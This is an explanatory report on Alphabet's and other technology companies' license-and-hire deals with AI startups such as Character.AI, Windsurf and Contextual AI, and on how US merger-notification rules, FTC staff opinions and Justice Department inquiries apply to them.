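# Alphabet's license-and-hire deals and US antitrust scrutiny, from Character.AI to Contextual AI

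## How a license-and-hire deal works and when US law requires merger review

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, agreed to license technology from the startup Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including its co-founder and chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) put the payment at roughly $100 million, and Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) put it at $80 million to $90 million.

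Alphabet's agreement with Contextual AI is a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a startup's key people and pays to license its technology without buying the startup, which stays a separate company. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have all made such deals with AI startups since 2024. A company planning a large acquisition in the United States usually has to notify the government and then wait, so that officials can decide whether to oppose it. Federal staff have long taken the position that a company that only hires people and takes a non-exclusive license has acquired nothing that triggers this duty.

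Officials and reporters often call these deals acquihires, but the term originally meant the purchase of a company mainly for its staff. Such a purchase is subject to the same filing rules as any other, because the tests are based on the size of the deal and of the parties, not the motive. Some lawyers and scholars call the version that leaves the startup legally intact a "reverse acquihire."

### The parts of a deal

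Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a chatbot startup that investors had valued at over $4 billion. According to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, the deal began with job offers. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, left to run a new Microsoft division, and another founder, Karén Simonyan, went with him, along with nearly all of the seventy or so employees. Formally, each of them resigned from one job and accepted another. Later acquirers have been more selective. Amazon hired nearly two-thirds of the staff of Adept AI and about a quarter of the staff of the robotics startup Covariant.

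Microsoft also paid Inflection $620 million for a license to its technology. The licenses in these deals have been non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using its technology and license it to others. Such a license gives the acquirer less than ownership would, but it may be all the acquirer needs, because its new employees built the technology and the license lets them keep working on it.

Microsoft paid a further $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares. Here Microsoft paid the company, which immediately used the money to pay off its investors. Fridman quotes three other legal scholars, Brian Broughman, Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, who regard the license fee in such deals as "really a means to pay off" the venture capital funds behind the startup. Their interpretation fits what Inflection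 did with the money, though the payment alone does not prove the motive. It would also explain why a company pays hundreds of millions of dollars for a nonexclusive license from a firm that is losing the engineers who would keep the technology current. Founders also have reason to want investors paid, since unhappy investors may sue.

After the deal, the startup still has its technology and some cash, and new managers run it. Inflection's new leaders, for example, gave up on its consumer chatbot and began selling its technology to businesses. Employees who received no offer stay at the startup, often with shares that are now worthless. In theory, the startup can still compete with the company that hired its founders.

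### What companies must report

The basic rule of US merger law is Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or create a monopoly. At first it covered only stock purchases, so companies could avoid it by buying assets instead, until Congress extended it to asset purchases in 1950. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce it.

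For the merger law's first six decades, companies could complete a deal without telling the agencies in advance. The government then had to sue to break up the combined business, which enforcers complained was like trying to unscramble an omelet. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) traces the present system to these complaints. In 1976 Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which requires companies to notify both agencies of certain large acquisitions and wait a set period before completing them.

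The Act covers acquisitions of voting securities (shares that carry a vote), controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations, such as partnerships, and assets, which need not be physical. Fridman cites a 1990 exchange in which FTC staff agreed that the Act covered a purchase consisting only of intangibles, including customer lists, trade secrets, know-how and goodwill.

Whether acquiring something on that list requires review also depends on its value. For assets, the FTC uses the price paid or the fair market value, whichever is greater. It adjusts the dollar thresholds every year. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the current ones, in force since February 17, 2026.

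| Value of the acquisition | Duty to file |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | None |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if the parties also meet the size-of-person test |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies |

The lower figure is the size-of-transaction threshold, and the payments reported for Contextual AI were below it. According to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), the parties generally meet the size-of-person test when one has at least $267.8 million in total assets or annual net sales and the other has at least $26.8 million. The largest technology companies easily exceed the higher figure, so in practice the result depends on the startup. A young company with a high valuation but little cash and hardly any revenue can fail the test.

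Companies that have to file pay a fee, from $35,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.46 million for those of $5.869 billion or more. They also fill in a form, which the FTC expanded in 2025. A federal court in Texas struck down the new version in February 2026. DLA Piper (2026) expected the older rules to stay in effect for a considerable period, even if the FTC met its aim of proposing new ones by the end of the year. The lawsuit was about what companies must disclose and didn't change the thresholds or the waiting period.

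After filing, the companies must wait, usually 30 days, before they can close the deal. In most cases the waiting period simply runs out, or the agency ends it early at the companies' request. If officials want more documents and data, they issue a second request. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and waited a further period, usually another 30 days. King & Spalding, a law firm, likens a second request to an extensive subpoena and estimates that full compliance takes three to six months or more. The legal fees can run to millions of dollars, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*. On July 23, 2026, the Justice Department announced a return to more narrowly targeted second requests, partly to reduce that cost.

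Few deals receive a second request. Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report* counts 2,006 reported transactions in fiscal year 2025 and 41 second requests, about 2.1 percent. For most companies, a filing means a fee, some paperwork and a wait of up to a month. A dominant technology company buying a promising AI startup has more reason than most to fear a longer review. Because AI researchers can leave at any time, the buyer could lose much of what it set out to acquire during a six-month delay.

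### Why a non-exclusive license and a new employee do not count

Whether a license-and-hire deal needs a filing depends on what counts as "assets". The FTC's Premerger Notification Office administers the HSR rules and answers lawyers who write in about particular deals. Its answers are informal staff views and do not bind the Commission, but lawyers plan deals around them.

The office's position on licenses starts from patents. A patent is an asset because its owner can use an invention commercially and stop everyone else from doing so. In a 2013 rule on drug patents, published in the Federal Register, the FTC reasoned that an exclusive license gives the licensee the same rights. If the licensee can exclude everyone else, including the company that granted the license, the deal is in substance a purchase of the patent and could harm competition in the same way. Drug companies had been reporting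 such licenses since the early 1980s. The 2013 rule applies only to the drug industry, but the FTC added that exclusive licenses in other industries may still be reportable under the general rules.

That reasoning does not apply to a non-exclusive license. In a 2009 exchange about a medical product, a lawyer restated the office's view that a license must be "exclusive even against the grantor" to count as an acquisition, because a grantor that keeps the right to use the technology has not parted with it. FTC staff (2009) agreed. In another exchange, the grantor had promised to license nobody else and did not intend to make the products in question, but FTC staff still classed the license as non-exclusive because the contract left the grantor free to make them.

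The FTC has previously changed which patent licenses count as acquisitions. In the 2009 case, staff did not count the license as an asset because the grantor had kept the right to manufacture the product for the licensee. Under the 2013 rule, a drug patent license can now be a reportable acquisition even if the grantor keeps that limited right. The FTC made the change because drug companies had begun to keep small parts of their rights, and the old test no longer identified the deals that amounted to a sale. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. The rule covers only transfers of exclusive rights. The FTC said that if two companies share the right to use a patent, the license is not exclusive and does not have to be reported.

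Hiring is outside the Act because an employer does not own its employees, so a competitor that hires them has not acquired anything from that employer. The office has extended this reasoning to payments that make hiring easier. In May 2002, it answered a question about a plan that closely resembled a license-and-hire deal. A professional services firm planned to hire a number of partners from a competitor, pay the competitor to waive their non-competition agreements, and take non-exclusive software licenses from it. The payments might exceed $50 million, then the reporting threshold. Staff at the FTC (2002) agreed that the firm did not have to file, since paying an employer to waive a non-competition agreement is not the acquisition of an asset.

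According to the standard practice manual, as cited in a lawyer's letter to the FTC (2006), money paid to a seller for helping persuade its employees to join the buyer also does not count. The lawyer hoped for the same answer for a client that was buying a record-keeping business made up almost entirely of customer contracts. Staff disagreed because the contracts were assets that the client was purchasing. Later that year, however, staff at the FTC (2006) accepted that a company could pay more than $100 million to win over a competitor's customer, and offer jobs to the competitor's employees who served that customer, without filing. Those employees made up between 18 and 25 percent of the competitor's workforce. The lawyer in that case argued that the new contract created an asset and did not transfer an existing one.

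Staff developed this position long before the AI deals, for transactions in which a business lost some of its people and carried on. None of these letters deals with a company that loses its founders and most of its engineers at once, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how many people leave or on the price. In 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer applied it to the chipmaker NVIDIA's deal with Groq, a smaller chip company, and concluded that the deal needed no filing. NVIDIA had agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive license and had hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers.

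### The same startup, bought and not bought

A hypothetical example shows at what point the duty to file for merger review stops applying. Suppose a technology company with many billions of dollars in annual sales values a startup at $500 million. The startup has 100 employees and $60 million in total assets, mostly cash.

In the first version, the technology company buys all the shares for $500 million. Shares are voting securities, so the Act covers the purchase. The price is above $133.9 million but below $535.5 million, so the size of the parties also matters. The buyer's size far exceeds $267.8 million, and the startup's $60 million in assets exceeds $26.8 million. Both companies must therefore notify the agencies. The fee is $110,000, and they cannot close for 30 days. If a second request follows, they may wait for most of a year.

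Now suppose the technology company spends the same sum without buying any shares. It hires the founders and 40 engineers. It pays the startup $470 million for a non-exclusive license to its software and models, and $30 million to waive the employees' non-competition agreements and promise not to sue. The startup distributes most of the money to its shareholders and appoints a new chief executive.

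None of the $500 million counts toward the $133.9 million threshold, because the buyer has acquired neither voting securities nor assets. The employment contracts transfer nothing that the startup owned. The $30 million is like the payment for waivers in the 2002 letter, so it does not count. The other $470 million does not count either, because it pays for a license that leaves the startup free to use its own technology. The engineers can therefore start work the next morning, without waiting for merger review.

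The companies would have to file if the license excluded everyone else, including the startup, because the $470 million would then be the price of an asset. A license that is exclusive for only one territory or one kind of use can also require a filing. They would also have to file if the technology company took over customer contracts or computing equipment worth more than the threshold. A license can also be non-exclusive in name only. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a startup that grants the license and then dissolves, leaving nobody else to use the technology. Under FTC Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard devices for avoiding a filing and look at a deal's substance, though lawyers dispute whether the rule applies to license-and-hire deals.

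Some startup purchases don't get a review either. If the startup in the example had less than $26.8 million in both assets and annual sales, the technology company could have bought it outright for $500 million without notifying the government. To show that a license-and-hire deal avoided a filing, one has to show that buying the same startup would have required one.

### Challenging a deal that nobody reported

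The HSR Act determines who must give notice of a deal. The deal's legality falls under Section 7, which applies to acquisitions of any size. The agencies can investigate a deal that nobody had to report and ask a court to undo it after it closes. Even a deal that they reviewed and let through can be challenged later.

The agencies seldom use their power to challenge unreported deals. The FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report* says the vast majority of merger enforcement actions concern reported deals, and the Congressional Research Service calls challenges to completed mergers rare. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, however, says the agencies routinely review deals below the reporting threshold and often challenge them. Both accounts may be true, since only about 15 to 20 percent of US deals are reportable, but the agencies' own account is the better guide to where most of their effort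 goes.

Section 7 bans harmful acquisitions of stock or assets, so the government would also have to persuade a court that hiring a team and licensing its technology amounts to an acquisition, a step it can skip when challenging a purchase. The Premerger Notification Office's position on licenses would not settle that question. In its 2013 rule, the FTC said it was not limiting the "much broader definition of an asset" used elsewhere in merger law, and in 2017 the agencies announced that they would apply merger analysis to licenses that are non-exclusive in name but exclusive in fact. The older Sherman Act, which bans monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, does not require an acquisition.

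Unreported deals are harder for the agencies to challenge. When companies file, they cannot close the deal until the waiting period ends, and if the agencies issue a second request, the companies have every reason to produce their documents quickly. Officials who object can ask a court for a preliminary injunction while the two businesses are still separate, though they often do not need to, since most companies drop or restructure a deal once the agencies raise concerns. With an unreported deal, the agencies may first hear of it from the press. They then have to gather evidence while the new employees are already at work, and the companies lose nothing by delaying.

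Any harm to competition builds up in the meantime. Before 1976, Fridman notes, court orders to sell off an acquired business often came more than five years after the merger. A license-and-hire deal is likely to be even harder to reverse. A court can order a company to sell a factory or give up a license, but it cannot send engineers back to an employer they have left, and by then the startup may have paid out the money and gone into another business. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which the DOJ joined, describes deals of this type that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". Fridman found no divestiture order that defined employees as assets. The closest was a 2019 order that barred Disney from interfering if the buyer of the divested business tried to hire the people who ran it.

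## 2024: the Character.AI agreement and the first federal inquiries

Alphabet made its deal with Character.AI in August 2024, five months after Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection. The most detailed official account of the Inflection deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain. It describes several contracts that Microsoft signed alongside the job offers. The license covered Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for recruiting the staff. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the startup could spend it. For a transition period, Microsoft agreed to have some of the engineers it had just hired give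 Inflection technical help. The last two terms helped keep Inflection in business.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection was not an option because the purchase would have brought no material synergies. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or its users or trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but that some pointed to further motives, which the CMA redacted from the published decision. Microsoft's explanation would account for its not buying the whole company, but not for its licensing the technology it wanted instead of buying only that technology.

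Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, a startup that had raised $414 million. Griffith and Metz reported in *New AI deal*, an August 2024 New York Times article, that Amazon paid at least $330 million for a license and that much of the money went toward repaying Adept's investors. Amazon also offered $100 million in retention bonuses to the Adept employees who joined it.

### Google's agreement with Character.AI

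Character.AI runs a service where people talk to chatbots that imitate real or invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had both worked on AI at Google. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. He left Google in 2021 after the company refused to release a chatbot he had developed, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop.

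Character.AI raised $193 million from investors, who valued it at $1 billion in its last funding round. In September 2023 it was seeking hundreds of millions more at a valuation above $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It talked to Google, among other companies, about an investment. By summer 2024, according to the Journal, it had begun to flounder.

Character.AI announced the agreement with Google on August 2, 2024. Shazeer and De Freitas would return to Google, and Character.AI's general counsel, Dominic Perella, would become interim chief executive. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, a DeepLearning.AI article, 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees, all from its research team, went with the founders to work on Google's Gemini models. Griffith and Metz put the share at about 20 percent. Microsoft had hired almost everyone at Inflection, whereas Google hired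 people who built Character.AI's models and left most of the people who ran its product.

Google also received a non-exclusive license to the startup's language models. EM360Tech describes it as a one-off license to the models that existed at the time, so Google was not paying for later improvements. Few were likely, since DeepLearning.AI reported that the startup would stop developing its own models and build on freely available ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Character.AI's own announcement was less definite. It referred to "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs," as quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*.

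Reuters' *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* quoted a Google spokesperson who was "particularly thrilled to welcome back Noam" and mentioned "a small number of his colleagues." Google made Noam Shazeer a vice president and one of three leaders of its work on Gemini. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

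### How the license fee reached the shareholders

Neither company disclosed the price. Griffith and Metz, citing two people with knowledge of the deal, reported that Google agreed to pay $3 billion. The Journal later put the payment at around $2.7 billion. Perella, who was then running Character.AI, also used the $2.7 billion figure, according to EM360Tech.

Google's payment to Character.AI was officially a license fee. Character.AI used most of it to buy out its shareholders at a reported $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. According to Sisco (2025), *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, the buyout price valued the whole company at $2.5 billion. Google held no shares after the buyout. The employees owned Character.AI through a cooperative, Perella said.

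The reported figures are consistent. Griffith and Metz said $2.5 billion of the fee would go to shareholders, which matches the cost of buying every share at a $2.5 billion valuation. They also reported that Shazeer owned 30 to 40 percent of the company and stood to receive between $750 million and $1 billion, which is 30 to 40 percent of $2.5 billion. The rest of the fee, between $200 million and $500 million depending on which total is right, would have been left to fund the startup's operations.

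Google therefore paid roughly what the whole company would have cost, and the money went to the people who would have received it in a takeover, but the shares went back to the startup and its employees instead of to Google. Some early reports were unclear about this. SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, wrote that Google itself was buying out the investors. If Google had bought their shares directly, it would have acquired voting securities and, at that price, would have had to notify the agencies unless an exemption applied.

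The fee also helped to bring Shazeer back. Google could have offered him a salary and stock, but he owned a large part of a startup whose value depended heavily on his staying, and the buyout turned that stake into cash. According to the Journal, Google employees widely regarded his return as the main reason for the payment. The license alone would be hard to value at $2.7 billion, since it covered a fixed set of models from a company about to give up most of its model development.

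Comparing the payments with the filing thresholds gives a first indication of which deals avoided a review. In 2024, the size-of-transaction threshold was $119.5 million (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024).

| Startup and large company | Reported payment | Would buying the startup at that price have required a filing? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | About $650 million | Yes, unless an exemption applied |
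| Adept, Amazon | At least $330 million | Only if the parties met the size-of-person test |
| Character.AI, Google | $2.7 billion to $3 billion | Yes, unless an exemption applied |

The payments to Inflection and Character.AI exceeded even the 2026 threshold of $535.5 million, above which the size of the parties no longer matters. The comparison is especially close for Character.AI because its shareholders were paid out at a price for the whole company.

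Google avoided a review, but that does not prove it chose the deal's structure for that purpose. Three people involved in license-and-hire deals told Griffith and Metz that large technology companies wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny while trying to get ahead in AI. They were speaking about such deals in general, and Google declined to comment on antitrust scrutiny. But Google had reason to expect a difficult review. On the Monday after Character.AI's announcement, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

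License-and-hire deals also let founders continue their research without having to make a business profitable, and they paid investors quickly. A company that mainly wanted the researchers might prefer not to run a consumer chatbot service. That explains why Google would not take over Character.AI, but it explains less well why Google would pay the startup's shareholders as though it were buying the whole company.

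### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC began examining AI deals before Microsoft, Amazon or Google made any of these three. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships with one another. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study, even without a particular enforcement case in mind.

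The study covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In each, a large cloud provider had invested billions of dollars in an AI developer, which promised to spend billions on the investor's cloud services. The FTC asked for the agreements, the reasons behind them, and the companies' own analyses of competition. It also asked how the investors influenced decisions such as product releases.

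FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Drawing on press reports, they put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at at least $3 billion. Google's shares in Anthropic were reportedly nonvoting. Since the HSR Act covers voting securities, a company can buy nonvoting shares without filing. Google could thus put billions of dollars into an AI startup through either a license-and-hire deal or nonvoting shares, without the notice that buying the startup would require, though the investment in Anthropic left Anthropic's founders and staff in place.

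The study revealed little else about Google. The law protects confidential business information, so staff combined or anonymized what they learned from the companies' internal documents. They reported, for example, that at least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other. One of the five companies, which the study did not name, called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. This helps explain why a large company would want a startup's engineers as well as a license to its technology.

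The study did not cover license-and-hire deals, but staff noted a recent rise in them and cited news coverage of the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI agreements. They also observed that the former heads of these startups now held some of the most important AI jobs at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Staff wrote that the cloud partnerships might concentrate scarce AI talent in a few firms, but reached no conclusion. They did not judge whether any company had broken the law, and said that measuring the effects on competition would require evidence from other companies in the market.

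For background, staff returned to a 2021 FTC study of acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had not been required to report. The study counted 616 such transactions between 2010 and 2019. Ninety-four were above the size-of-transaction threshold but did not need a filing for other reasons. In more than three-quarters of the 616, founders and key employees accepted non-compete clauses. So large technology companies were buying startups without merger review, and trying to keep the startups' people, well before the license-and-hire deals. The comparison with the thresholds above therefore also calls for caution, because a high price does not always mean that a purchase must be reported.

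The FTC voted 5–0 to release the report on AI partnerships, but two commissioners objected to part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, called the study "notably narrow in scope" and argued that it could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section on possible harms, which includes the discussion of talent, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism." The objection to the evidence was fair, since staff had said they were not analyzing competitive effects. Ferguson, who later became chair of the FTC, still wrote in the same statement that the agency must stop large technology companies from trying to blunt competition by controlling AI innovators.

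### The inquiry into the Inflection deal

The FTC's other inquiry was about the license-and-hire structure itself. On June 6, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to gain control of the startup while avoiding review. The FTC had subpoenaed both companies for documents going back two years, according to Redmond Channel Partner's summary of the report.

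A Microsoft spokesperson said the company took its reporting duties under the HSR Act seriously and was "confident that we have complied with those obligations," according to Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*. Microsoft said the agreements gave it a chance to recruit people for Copilot and let Inflection pursue an independent business. Earlier FTC staff letters on hiring and non-exclusive licenses supported Microsoft's position. The FTC would have had to explain why those letters did not apply, or depart from them, to show that the companies should have filed.

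Fortune (2024), citing Reuters, reported in July that the FTC was also asking questions about Amazon's deal with Adept. Both inquiries were public when Google signed its agreement with Character.AI a few weeks later, but Google still used much the same structure, for a far larger sum.

The CMA concluded its own investigation of the Inflection deal in September 2024, about seven weeks after formally opening it. British merger law asks whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and a group of employees with the know-how to carry on a business activity can be an enterprise. The CMA decided that Microsoft had taken over at least part of Inflection's business, so the deal counted as a merger. It added that hiring a team could be enough even without a license or other assets.

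The CMA then cleared the deal. Pi accounted for a very small share of British visits to chatbot websites, and Inflection had not increased or sustained its user numbers as many competitors had. Rival developers did not see Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, as a serious competitive threat. The American agencies might have reached the same result if they had reviewed the deal in advance, but the CMA's findings about Inflection would be of little use to them in assessing Character.AI, which had different products and users.

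By the end of 2024, the FTC had not announced a conclusion in its investigation of whether Microsoft should have filed. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had challenged a license-and-hire deal in court. The Justice Department's investigation of Google's agreement with Character.AI became public in May 2025.

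## 2025: the Justice Department's Character.AI investigation and the Windsurf deal

On May 22, 2025, Sisco reported for Bloomberg that Justice Department officials had recently told Google they were examining its agreement with Character.AI. They were looking at whether Google had structured the agreement to avoid formal merger review. Sisco's sources asked not to be named because the investigation was confidential. The Justice Department declined to comment, and Character.AI did not respond to Bloomberg.

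The investigation was civil, so it could lead to a lawsuit, a court order or a financial penalty, but not a criminal conviction. It was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Sisco cautioned that the department might never act. The FTC had begun asking the same question about Microsoft and Inflection a year earlier, under President Biden, so official interest in license-and-hire deals had continued after the change of administration.

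### What the department could investigate

The question officials raised with Google falls under the HSR Act. If the Act required the companies to report the agreement in 2024, they broke the law by not doing so, even if the deal did not harm competition. As with the Inflection deal, officials would have to show that the FTC staff's position on hiring and non-exclusive licenses did not cover the agreement, or that Rule 801.90 overrode that position. The rule applies to devices used "for the purpose of avoiding" a filing, so Google's internal documents about why it chose a license could matter as much as the contract.

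The department could also ask whether the agreement was anticompetitive, which would require evidence about the market, such as whether Character.AI had been a serious competitor to Google and whether it stopped being one when its research team left.

Google spokesperson Peter Schottenfels told Bloomberg that the company was "always happy to answer any questions from regulators." He said Google was excited that people from Character.AI had joined, but added that "we have no ownership stake and they remain a separate company."

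Both statements fit the known terms of the agreement, but they rule out only a purchase of shares. Google's reply did not address whether the license and the hiring of the research team together amounted to acquiring part of Character.AI's business.

Nine months later, the investigation had no publicly known result. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to the heads of both agencies, dated February 4, senators wrote that the Justice Department "is currently probing" the agreement. Their only source for this was Bloomberg's article from the previous May, so the letter does not confirm that the investigation was still open. The department can close a civil investigation without announcing it.

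### The request for notice of Google's AI deals

When Bloomberg published its report, the Justice Department was also asking federal judge Amit Mehta for the right to examine Google's AI acquisitions before they closed, including those too small to require an HSR filing. The request was part of a lawsuit over Google's search engine that the department and 11 states had filed in October 2020. In August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default on their products. Mehta then had to decide on remedies.

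By then, many people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, Mehta recalled that no witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but that the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Much of that hearing was therefore about how to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

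The government's first proposal, in November 2024, would have forced Google to sell its AI investments and barred it from acquiring an interest in any company with a competing AI product that answers users' queries. The government withdrew this demand on March 7, 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains that evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." The government was still worried that Google would use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of Google's deals instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025), the revised proposal let Google keep existing investments such as its stake in Anthropic.

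Under the revised proposal, Google would have had to tell the government before it acquired "any interest in, or part of, any company" that competed with it in search or search advertising, or that controlled a generative AI product. It would also have had to give notice before entering or expanding a joint venture, partnership or collaboration with such a company. Google would have supplied the information that an HSR filing requires and then waited 30 days after answering all the government's requests. Deals that already needed an HSR filing would have been exempt. The government would still have had to go to court to block a deal.

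At closing argument, a government lawyer described the proposal as the HSR process without the thresholds. Removing the thresholds alone would have made little difference for license-and-hire deals. Google's payment to Character.AI was more than twenty times the threshold, yet in the FTC staff's view the agreement needed no filing. The proposal's words "partnership" and "collaboration" might still have covered such an agreement, and so might "part of" a company, if a judge had accepted that a research team qualifies. Mehta did not have to decide this because he rejected the whole requirement.

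The government argued mainly that Google might use acquisitions or joint ventures to undo the effect of the other remedies, and that officials needed to follow a quickly changing market. It also argued that the notice requirement would not harm AI startups. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), filed a week after Bloomberg's report on Character.AI, relied on testimony from Google's own economic expert, Lorin Hitt. Hitt had testified that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI," so startups could find other investors if the requirement slowed Google down.

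The lawyers also cited Hitt's testimony that AI researchers change jobs often, making talent available to any company. This supported their argument about startups, but it could weaken a case against license-and-hire deals. If competitors can easily hire equally good researchers, they lose less when Google hires one startup's team. By contrast, FTC staff had warned in January 2025 that AI partnerships might concentrate scarce talent in a few firms.

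### Why the judge refused

Mehta rejected the notice requirement on September 2, 2025. An antitrust remedy has to address the conduct the court found illegal, and Google's illegal conduct was its contracts for distributing its search engine. His earlier ruling had "involved no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture by Google." Mehta held that a court may not guard against future violations unrelated to the proven ones, as requiring notice of acquisitions would do.

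Mehta relied on an earlier case against Microsoft, where a judge had rejected a similar but much broader request. The plaintiffs in that case wanted Microsoft to report investments of any size in a wide range of industries and to give 60 days' notice before taking an exclusive license to another company's technology. As Mehta's opinion describes it, even that proposal mentioned only exclusive licenses.

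Mehta based his refusal on the limits of the lawsuit. He did not find that Google's AI deals were harmless or that the agencies had no reason to examine them. The Justice Department kept its ordinary powers to investigate, but it still had no right to advance notice of deals that fell outside the HSR Act.

Other parts of his decision did restrict Google's AI business. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on December 5, bars Google from requiring phone makers to distribute its Gemini chatbot as a condition of getting its app store. Google also may not pay them to keep competing AI products off their phones. Agreements that require or pay a company to distribute Gemini can last no longer than a year. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies that plan to compete with it in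 search.

Mehta allowed Google to pay for Gemini's placement and to promote it in Google's own products, such as Chrome. He noted that Meta, Microsoft and xAI also distribute their AI through their own products, and he did not want to put Google at a disadvantage in a market he considered highly competitive.

The judgment does not require Google to report acquisitions, investments or licenses. It was to take effect 60 days after Mehta signed it and last six years. A committee of technical experts monitors whether Google complies and can inspect the company's documents and source code, but the committee's job is to enforce the judgment, which does not cover hiring a startup's researchers.

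In *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, an advisory on the September decision, the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed predicted that Google would appeal the finding of monopolization and said the Justice Department might appeal the scope of the remedies. It thought the process could take years. To see Google's AI deals in advance, the government would have to persuade the appeals court that Mehta was wrong to reject the notice requirement.

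### OpenAI's failed purchase of Windsurf

On July 11, 2025, while Mehta was still considering that requirement, Google made a license-and-hire deal with Windsurf, a startup formerly called Codeium that made an AI coding assistant. Windsurf had about 250 employees and had raised $243 million from investors, who valued it at $1.25 billion in 2024.

OpenAI had tried to buy Windsurf first. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Bloomberg reported in early May that OpenAI had agreed to pay $3 billion. OpenAI would have acquired Windsurf's staff, technology and users. On the day of the report, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a "big announcement tomorrow" on social media, but none came.

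OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf collapsed partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's intellectual property under its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate also expired. Google's agreement and the end of OpenAI's purchase both became public on July 11, according to Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025).

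### What Google got for $2.4 billion

Mohan and his co-founder, Douglas Chen, joined Google DeepMind along with some of Windsurf's research and development staff. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) describes the staff who moved as a small group, whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* describes them as much of the research and development team. Both may be right, since most of Windsurf's 250 employees worked outside research and development and stayed at the company. Jeff Wang, who had run the business side, became interim chief executive.

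Google also received a non-exclusive license to some of Windsurf's technology, so Windsurf could still license it to others. PYMNTS's *Google Lands Key AI Talent from Windsurf in $2.4 Billion Licensing Deal* (2025) cites a Reuters report quoting a person familiar with the deal, who said Google took no shares or controlling interest. Windsurf kept its products and business customers. The AI company Cognition bought what was left of Windsurf later that month.

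Reports put the total at about $2.4 billion but differ on what it covered. Reuters described the whole sum as license fees. The Information, as cited by The Decoder, reported that it also included several years of pay for the employees who moved to Google. If so, the license itself cost less than $2.4 billion.

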